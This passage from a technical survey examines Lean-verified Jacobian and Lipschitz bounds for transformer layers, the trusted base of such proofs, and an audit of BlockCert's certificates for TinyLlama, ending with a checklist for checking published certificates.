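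Both intervals can be wide. The GELU rule allows tanh to take any value in $[-1,1]$, so for an input of exactly 1 it gives $[0,1]$, although the output is 0.84. The documentation's LayerNorm example has entries between 0.9 and 1.1. Their mean is in the same range, so interval arithmetic allows a difference of up to 0.2 between an entry and the mean, even when all entries are equal and the difference is zero. The file also defines a transformer block without attention, but it contains no derivative bounds. LeanCert's general tools include checked differentiation of mathematical expressions, which might supply slope bounds for activations such as GELU.

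### Proofs about derivatives

Other Lean proofs show that a formula or a program computes the right derivative. Given an input $X$ and a vector $y$, backpropagation computes the product $J(X)^\top y$ rather than the whole Jacobian $J(X)$. TorchLean's *Autograd Proofs* describes a theorem that the backward pass for scaled dot-product attention returns exactly this product, where $J$ is the true derivative. A companion theorem gives the derivative of softmax. According to TorchLean's current introduction, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, similar proofs cover 166 inputs across nearly all of the library's built-in operations, under conditions such as a non-zero divisor.

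The lean4-mlir project goes from such proofs to GPU code. *On Verification*, in Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4, reports 48 theorems about backward passes, for single operations and whole networks, including a vision transformer. The theorems for attention, softmax and GELU hold at every input, and those for LayerNorm do too if $\epsilon>0$. Those for ReLU hold only where no ReLU input is exactly zero.

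None of these theorems bounds the size of the Jacobian. For the map $x\mapsto\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}x$, such a theorem would prove that the derivative is this matrix, but not that its spectral norm is 6.71. A proved backward pass makes power iteration more trustworthy because it rules out a wrong derivative formula, but the estimate is still a lower bound at one input. The project also proves Lipschitz constants for the loss of a linear classifier and uses them to show that a training step reduces the loss, but these constants do not bound how a layer responds to its input.

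Some derivative theorems prove less than their names suggest. In its general theorem for ReLU, lean4-mlir defines the backward pass as the derivative, so the equality it proves between them is true by definition. At the kink, both are the default value 0. The project therefore proves the usual formula in a separate theorem for points away from the kink. TorchLean avoids the problem by registering a derivative proof only if it is about the stored backward pass, so a statement such as "backward = backward" doesn't count.

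### A Jacobian bound for softmax attention

One project does prove a norm bound for part of the attention Jacobian. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, want to know which parts of a prompt influence a language model's output. They prove in Lean that, for a causal attention head and an earlier position $j<i$,

$$\Big\|\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial u_j}\Big\|_2\le\alpha_{ij}\,\|W_O\|_2\Big(\|W_V\|_2+\frac{|v_j-\bar v_i|\,|q_i|\,\|W_K\|_2}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big),\qquad\bar v_i=\sum_l\alpha_{il}v_l .$$

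Here $u_j$ is the normalised token at position $j$, $c_i$ is the head's output at position $i$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight between the two positions. The two terms come from the value and the key of token $j$. A token that receives no attention therefore has no first-order influence through that head. A second theorem extends the bound to a stack of layers by summing the influence along every attention path. The paper's proofs total 2,266 lines of Lean.

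The inequality leaves out the case $j=i$, where a token changes its own output. In that case the query changes too, and its contribution can dominate. In the earlier example with scalar tokens $0$, $10$ and $-10$, suppose the zero token comes last, so that it can attend to the other two. Its output has derivative $1/3$ with respect to each of the other two, exactly the value that the inequality gives, but 67 with respect to the zero token. In the theorem for a stack, Xu and colleagues assume a bound for this case.

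The bound also applies only at one recorded input, because the attention weights and the vectors on the right-hand side come from that input. There is no numerical certificate for a set of inputs. So the Lean proof establishes a Jacobian bound for softmax attention, but it does not bound the full Jacobian or give a Lipschitz constant over an input set.

A machine-checked proof of the bound $\|W_V\|_2(1+2a)$, derived earlier for tokens of length at most $R$, looks feasible. It needs only the derivative of softmax, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the fact that attention weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the fact that the weighted variance of the tokens is at most $R^2$. TorchLean contains the softmax derivative and Mathlib contains the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, but none of the projects discussed here combines these ingredients into a proof of the bound.

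The Lipschitz constant of softmax is often proved only on paper. *Power Law Graph Attention* (Gokden, 2026) analyses a variant of attention and includes a table of what Lean has and has not checked. Lean has checked that softmax weights are positive, add up to 1 and do not change when all scores rise by the same amount. The table lists the softmax Lipschitz bound and the LayerNorm Lipschitz constant as prose only. Gokden also proves in Lean that $N$ applications of a $K$-Lipschitz map multiply distances by at most $K^N$, but this theorem takes $K$ as given. Gokden warns that checking the core results provides no evidence for the unchecked claims that accompany them.

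*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* gives a short row-sum argument that proves the missing softmax lemma on paper for the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Ataei proves, also on paper, a version better suited to attention, which states that the absolute changes in the weights add up to at most half the difference between the largest and smallest changes in the scores. If every score rises by between 2.0 and 2.1, the weights therefore change by at most 0.05 in total. A bound that uses only the size of the score changes doesn't account for their being nearly equal.

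The following table compares the projects on each result a complete proof needs. "Assumed" means the user has to establish the result outside the proof.

| Result | Tobler and colleagues | TorchLean | LeanCert | Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4 | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal layer | Dense ReLU network, no biases | Attention with mask, whole blocks | LayerNorm and MLP, no attention in the block | Attention, LayerNorm, whole vision transformer | Causal pre-normalisation layer |
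| Derivative | Not needed | Proved | General expressions only | Proved | Proved between different tokens |
| Bounds over an input set | Proved for all inputs | Output ranges, without softmax or LayerNorm | Output ranges for GELU and LayerNorm | No | No, one input only |
| Operator norm | Proved for the weight matrices | No | No | No | Proved, except for a token's effect on itself |
| Lipschitz bound for the layer | Proved | No | No | No | No |
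| Identity of the weights | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Holds for any weights | Holds for any weights |
| Floating point | Outside the proof | Rounding bound for a block, under stated assumptions | Outside the proof | Rounding bounds for a small MLP, under an assumed rounding model | Outside the proof |

Combining the projects to fill the gaps would take extra work, because they define tensors and layers differently, and Tobler and colleagues use a different proof language. For example, to use TorchLean's softmax derivative in LeanCert, someone would have to prove that both libraries define the same function.

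### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything unproved that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. In Lean, it always includes the axioms the proof uses and the kernel, the small part of the system that checks every step of a finished proof.

Most of Mathlib rests on three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Any other axiom needs an explanation, because a project could declare the desired Lipschitz bound as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The command also reveals `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean continue past an unfinished proof. Xu and colleagues, Gokden and lean4-mlir all report that their theorems depend only on the standard three. Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4 also describes running 49 theorems through the kernel in a separate process to check the software that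 built the proofs.

An axiom check doesn't show that a theorem's assumptions are ever true. Budzinskiy and colleagues' rounding theorem, for instance, assumes an invertible matrix that GPT-2 small doesn't have. Lean would accept a correct formal proof of that theorem, but it still wouldn't apply to GPT-2 small.

Applying a soundness theorem also requires a proof that `check W B L c = true`. The kernel can evaluate the checker, which is slow but adds nothing to the trusted base. The alternative, `native_decide`, compiles the checker to machine code, runs it and accepts the result, which adds Lean's compiler and runtime to the trusted base. LeanCert uses the compiled route by default and offers a kernel-only mode that never falls back on it. Kernel evaluation may be too slow for transformers, because one block of GPT-2 small has about 7 million weights and a checker for its Jacobian would have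 to use each of them at least once.

Running the checker as an ordinary program can produce a log file with the word "accepted", which is evidence about that run, but it does not produce a Lean proof. According to TorchLean's introduction, a semantic guarantee needs the soundness theorem and its assumptions, and a Lean proof also needs kernel-checked evidence that the checker accepted the certificate.

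Importers are also part of the trusted base. TorchLean can capture the graph of a PyTorch or JAX model and check its structure and types, but its documentation states that these checks do not prove that the graph matches the Python program. George and colleagues point out that a mismatch can arise when an exporter records a single run, because it captures only the operations executed in that run. If the model takes a different branch for long texts, a graph recorded on a short text will omit that branch.

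The code that runs is often a separate, unverified version of the code in the proof, as with Murray's Python certifier. TorchLean proves that its mathematical definition of FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention in pieces, equals ordinary attention. But the graphics processor runs separate CUDA code, which must be tested or proved separately, according to TorchLean's guide.

lean4-mlir narrows this gap. It represents the backward pass as a data structure in Lean, proves that the structure's meaning equals the true derivative, and prints the code for the processor from the same structure. The printer, the compiler that processes its output, and the hardware are still unproved. The project compares the compiled code with an independent NumPy calculation, and the results agree to about $10^{-6}$.

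Lean checks only the statement written in Lean, so the formula printed in a paper can also differ from the one in the proof. To catch such mismatches, *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* compares 25 of its published derivative formulas with finite differences, the change in the output after a tiny change in the input.

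## Auditing a published certificate: BlockCert on TinyLlama

BlockCert combines a certificate, a set of Lipschitz constants and a Lean theorem, and enough of its numbers are public to compare the three. Andric designed it for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. Researchers in this field often replace part of a model with a simpler or edited version, and BlockCert documents how far the replacement departs from the original. Its main test model, TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, has 22 blocks and hidden vectors of 2,048 entries, and uses pre-normalisation with RMSNorm and a SwiGLU MLP (*TinyLlama*, 2024).

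### What the certificate records

The program runs the original model on a set of prompts and records the inputs and outputs of each block. It then builds a replacement block and runs it on the recorded inputs. In all the published extraction experiments, the replacement has the same architecture as the original and a copy of its weights, with no pruning or fitting. The two blocks are therefore meant to compute the same mathematical function. Andric attributes the remaining errors to numerical differences between the programs that run them.

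The error for one token is the Euclidean distance between the two output vectors. The certificate contains the largest error $\varepsilon$, the mean error and three coverage figures. Activation coverage is the share of tokens whose error is at most a threshold, for example 0.01. Path coverage is the share of tokens for which attention masks and other discrete choices match. Loss coverage is the share of the model's total prediction loss from tokens whose loss hardly changes when the model uses the replacement block.

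A block typically counts as certified if its activation coverage is at least 0.94 and its loss coverage is at least 0.9. Up to 6 per cent of tokens in a certified block can therefore exceed the error threshold by any amount. Block 15 had the lowest average coverage in TinyLlama, at 0.945, and its coverage fell to 0.91 on one prompt.

All of this goes into a JSON file, along with the model's name, a description of the prompts, and SHA-256 hashes of the stored weights and other data. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. A separate verifier checks the hashes, recomputes the metrics from the stored data, and confirms that the certified status follows from them.

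The main prompt set has ten prompts, including legal text, poetry and code, with 251 tokens in total. With selected blocks replaced at once, no token's hidden state differed from the original by more than 2.13 at any layer. With all blocks replaced, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts the text) differed from the original value of 253.16 by 0.00006. But perplexity averages over tokens, so better predictions on some can cancel worse ones on others.

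### Comparing the theorem with the evidence

Andric's Lean theorem is the error formula given at the start for a stack of approximate blocks: the total deviation is at most the sum of the block errors $\varepsilon_i$, each multiplied by the Lipschitz constants $L_j$ of all later blocks. For TinyLlama, its assumptions and the published evidence compare as follows:

| The theorem assumes | The evidence consists of |
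|---|---|
| Each error bound $\varepsilon_i$ holds for every input | Errors on ten prompts |
| Each block and its replacement are $L_i$-Lipschitz on the whole space | Constants for five of the 22 blocks, with the MLP part valid on a ball of radius 1 |
| One norm for errors and constants | Errors per token, and constants in an unspecified $\ell_2$ norm |
| Blocks that are exact functions | Outputs of floating-point programs |

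The first mismatch is smaller than it looks for the recorded prompts. In the derivation given earlier, the Lipschitz constant belonged to the original block, so the error bounds had to hold at the hidden states of the approximate stack. Andric's proof uses the replacement's constant instead:

$$\|\hat B_i(\hat x)-B_i(x)\|\le\|\hat B_i(\hat x)-\hat B_i(x)\|+\|\hat B_i(x)-B_i(x)\| .$$

The last term is the error at the original model's hidden state $x$, which is where BlockCert measures it, so the measured maxima can be used in the formula for the ten prompts. But on those prompts one can also run both models and compare the results directly. The formula would be useful for other prompts, but there are no error bounds for those. Mean errors changed little when Andric switched from four prompts to the ten (from 0.00169 to 0.00176 at block 0). That suggests similar errors on similar text, but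 it does not bound the largest error on an untested prompt.

The copied weights cause another difficulty. In exact arithmetic, a block and its copy have zero error, so the theorem gives a trivial bound of zero on the total deviation. The measured errors exist only in floating-point arithmetic, where a block has no useful Lipschitz constant, as the earlier float32 example showed. One could instead apply the theorem twice, comparing each program with the exact stack, and add the two bounds. This would require a bound on each program's rounding error, which comparing the two programs with each other does not provide.

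### Checking the reported errors

Andric describes the errors in his summary table as worst-case values per token, but some of them look like means. The entry for block 5 is 0.0066. On the same prompts, the block's activation coverage was 0.950, so 5 per cent of its tokens had errors above the threshold. If the threshold was 0.01, the largest error must be above 0.01. Elsewhere, Andric reports 0.00657 as the block's mean error on the four-prompt set.

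For block 15 the table has 0.024, and the mean error on the ten prompts was 0.0238. The coverage was 0.955, so with the same threshold, 95.5 per cent of the tokens contribute at most $0.955\times0.01=0.00955$ to that mean. The other 4.5 per cent have to supply the remaining 0.0143, so at least one of them has an error of

$$\frac{0.0143}{0.045}\approx0.32 ,$$

about 13 times the value in the table. This assumes only that the mean and the coverage average over the same tokens.

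The comparison of the stitched model with the original also needs checking. The layer with the largest mean error had a mean of 2.03, while the maximum error over all layers and tokens was 2.13, so nearly every token in that layer must have deviated by about the same amount. Rounding errors usually vary more from token to token, so it would be worth confirming that both programs recorded the same quantity there, for instance that both recorded it before the final normalisation.

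### Checking the Lipschitz constants

| Block | Reported error | Attention constant $K_{\text{attn}}$ | MLP constant $K_{\text{MLP}}$ | Block constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 570 | 1,100 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 1,300 | 210,000 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 120 | 1,500 | 180,000 |
| 15 | 0.024 | 100 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 260 | 1,900 | 490,000 |

The last column comes from the formula

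$$L_{\text{block}}\le(1+K_{\text{attn}})\,K_{\text{MLP}} ,$$

and the entries agree with it up to rounding. The 1 in the first factor accounts for the residual connection around attention, but the second factor has no such term. If both sublayers always output zero, the block is the identity and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, whereas the formula gives 0. The correct second factor is $1+K_{\text{MLP}}$, unless $K_{\text{MLP}}$ already includes the residual connection, and Andric describes it as a constant for the MLP sublayer. The error hardly matters here because the MLP constants are so large. Correcting it would raise the product over 22 such blocks by about 1.5 per cent. In a model with MLP constants near 0.1, the same formula would make each factor 11 times too small.

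In Andric's general description of a block, attention and the MLP are added in parallel, which would give a bound of $1+K_{\text{attn}}+K_{\text{MLP}}$, or about 1,700 for block 0. TinyLlama applies the two sublayers one after the other, so its bound should be a product.

The MLP constants come from the bound propagation library auto_LiRPA and hold on a Euclidean ball of radius 1. The paper does not specify the ball's centre or whether its points are hidden states or normalised tokens. With unit gain, RMSNorm gives a TinyLlama token a length of about $\sqrt{2048}\approx45$. A ball of radius 1 around zero would then contain no ordinary normalised token, and one around a recorded normalised token would cover only changes of up to about 2 per cent of the token's length.

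With constants this large, this ball is too small for the theorem. If block 1's constant is also near 200,000, an error of 0.002 after block 0 could grow in block 1 to about 400 in the worst case, which is outside the region where the MLP constants are valid.

A judge would also want to know how the program obtained a Euclidean constant. The method of Shi and colleagues uses the largest-entry norm, and converting its result to the Euclidean norm for vectors with 2,048 entries can increase it by a factor of 45. The radius of 1 could also hide the mistake of dividing a displacement bound by the radius and calling the result a Lipschitz constant, because the division leaves the number unchanged. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, but the paper omits the derivation needed to rule it out.

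The attention constants raise the same question about the input set. They are computed from the spectral norms of the weights, but dot-product attention has no finite constant over all inputs, so the formula must also assume a limit on the length of token vectors. The paper gives neither the formula nor the limit. For comparison, the earlier bound $1+2a$ gives 513 for a single head of TinyLlama's dimensions if all matrix norms are 1 and token vectors have length up to 45. TinyLlama has 32 query heads per layer, yet three of the five published constants for the whole attention sublayer are 150 or less. Small weight norms could explain this, as could a formula that leaves out the softmax terms. The constants of the two normalisations must also be included somewhere, but the block formula does not show them.

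### What the theorem gives with these numbers

The error from block 0 passes through 21 later blocks. If the 17 unpublished block constants are also around 200,000, these blocks can multiply it by

$$(2\times10^5)^{21}\approx2\times10^{111} .$$

With an error of 0.002, this term alone puts the bound on the total deviation at $4\times10^{108}$. Andric acknowledges that the bound is many orders of magnitude larger than the largest deviation he observed, 2.13, but he does not print the bound's value. Correcting the reported errors would make no practical difference, because replacing 0.002 with 0.3 adds only two to the exponent.

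The formula can also be solved for the Lipschitz constant. The five reported errors average 0.017. If every block had that error and the same Lipschitz constant, a constant of about 1.14 would give a total of 2.13. A constant of 1 would give only 0.37, or 0.90 if every block had the largest reported error, 0.041. Since the observed deviation was higher, either the blocks amplify errors somewhat, or some errors are larger than the table suggests. The rule that errors add up, which holds for constants of at most 1, therefore cannot be used with these figures.

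An editing experiment measures amplification more directly. Andric multiplied the output of block 15's MLP by 0.33 to see whether TinyLlama would refuse more harmful requests. By a keyword test, refusals rose from zero to three out of twelve. The edit changed the output of block 15 by at most 4.26 and the final hidden state by at most 42.23, so the change grew about tenfold over the last six blocks, or 1.47 times per block. With block constants of 200,000, the theorem allows growth by a factor of $6\times10^{31}$ over the same six blocks.

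Andric calls the tenfold growth an effective Lipschitz amplification factor, but it can only be a lower bound, because another edit or prompt could produce more growth. If both maxima cover the same prompts and tokens, the prompt with the largest final change had a change of at most 4.26 after block 15, so the Lipschitz constant of the last six blocks is at least 9.9 in the largest token norm. Given these data, the constant lies between 9.9 and about $10^{32}$, but the upper bound depends on constants whose input sets are unclear.

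### What a valid hash and replay establish

A successful replay shows that the stored files match the hashes, that the published interpreter reproduces the recorded errors and coverage to within a small tolerance, and that the block meets the stated thresholds. This is more than most interpretability results offer, because a reader can repeat the measurement and would notice if someone had changed the weights after the certificate was issued. Repeating the work is also quick, since extracting five TinyLlama blocks took about 30 seconds on a laptop-class machine.

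The hashes cover the files supplied with the certificate, but they do not by themselves show that the weights came from the public TinyLlama checkpoint or that the recorded outputs came from the original model. Because BlockCert copies the weights, an auditor can compare them with the public ones entry by entry, then run the original model to obtain fresh outputs. The certificate for the full model logs the Lipschitz constants, but the checks described for the verifier do not include recomputing them.

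Andric acknowledges most of these limits. He calls the certificates empirical summaries, distinguishes them from formal proofs, and makes no claim about unseen inputs. He describes the Lipschitz property as a modelling assumption and lists certified constants for full blocks over richer regions as future work. "Machine-checkable" in the paper's abstract therefore means that a computation can be repeated. No soundness theorem shows that a certificate accepted by the verifier implies a bound for every input in a set, and the replay does not use the Lean theorem.

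### Growth ratios that are not Lipschitz constants

Basu and colleagues use the same kind of error formula in their work on compressed transformers, but with much smaller growth factors. Their factors are the length ratios mentioned earlier, $K_i=|h_{i+1}|/|h_i|$, where $h_i$ is the hidden state that enters layer $i$. The product over all layers averaged 56 for Qwen3.5-2B, 102 for GPT-2 Small and 259 for Mistral-7B, and never exceeded 528. With these factors, the formula gives total errors of roughly 1 to 17. They warn that the ratios are not Lipschitz constants and that the result is a diagnostic rather than a worst-case guarantee.

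Writing out the product over $N$ layers shows why the warning matters:

$$\prod_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{|h_{i+1}|}{|h_i|}=\frac{|h_N|}{|h_0|} .$$

All the intermediate lengths cancel, so the product depends only on the first and last hidden states. It doesn't measure how any layer responds to a disturbance. Using these ratios in the error formula means assuming that an error grows exactly as fast as the hidden state.

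Their own measurements contradict this assumption. Their ratio $\rho$ compares squared relative errors before and after a layer, so an error grows by a factor of $K_i\sqrt\rho$. At the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, $\rho$ was 2.05, so the error grew 1.43 times as much as the length ratio predicts. $\rho$ was at least 1 in 14 of 31 layer transitions in Mistral-7B and in 17 of 35 in Qwen3-8B. The length ratio is therefore not an upper bound even for the disturbances they tested. They also put the operator norms of individual sublayer Jacobians at roughly 300 to 13,000. The largest product of length ratios over a whole model was 528, so the norm of a single sublayer can exceed it.

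Basu and colleagues' Lean proofs guarantee only that if compression replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $\hat W$, then $|Wx-\hat Wx|\le\|W-\hat W\|_2\,|x|$ for every $x$. More than 4.6 million numerical checks found no violation. They correctly treat this as a test of their code, since the inequality cannot fail in exact arithmetic.

The theorem meant to extend this to several layers has a name that suggests more than it proves. In the paper's inventory, `nonlinear_composition_bound` states that

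$$\varepsilon_1K+\varepsilon_2\le(\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)K\qquad\text{for }K\ge1 .$$

This inequality only relates numbers. Applying it to a network requires first proving that the output error of two layers is at most $\varepsilon_1K+\varepsilon_2$, and that proof requires $K$ to bound how much the second layer can amplify an error.

### A checklist for other certificates

1. For every constant, write down the function, both norms and the input set. If any of these is missing, ask for it before using the number.
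2. Mark each "for every input" in the theorem and find the evidence for it. A measurement on prompts covers those prompts only.
3. Compare reported maxima with the means and coverage figures for the same data.
4. Test the formula for a block on simple cases. When both sublayers output zero, it should give at least 1.
5. Check that the errors, as the theorem lets them grow, stay inside the set where the constants hold.
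6. Insert the published numbers into the theorem and compare the result with the largest observed deviation.
7. Look for measured growth above a claimed constant. One such case inside the input set, in the same norms and beyond what rounding can explain, refutes the claim.
8. Find out what the verifier recomputes, run it, and compare the weights with the original checkpoint.
9. Read the formal theorem itself, including its assumptions and axioms, and check that the layer appears in it.
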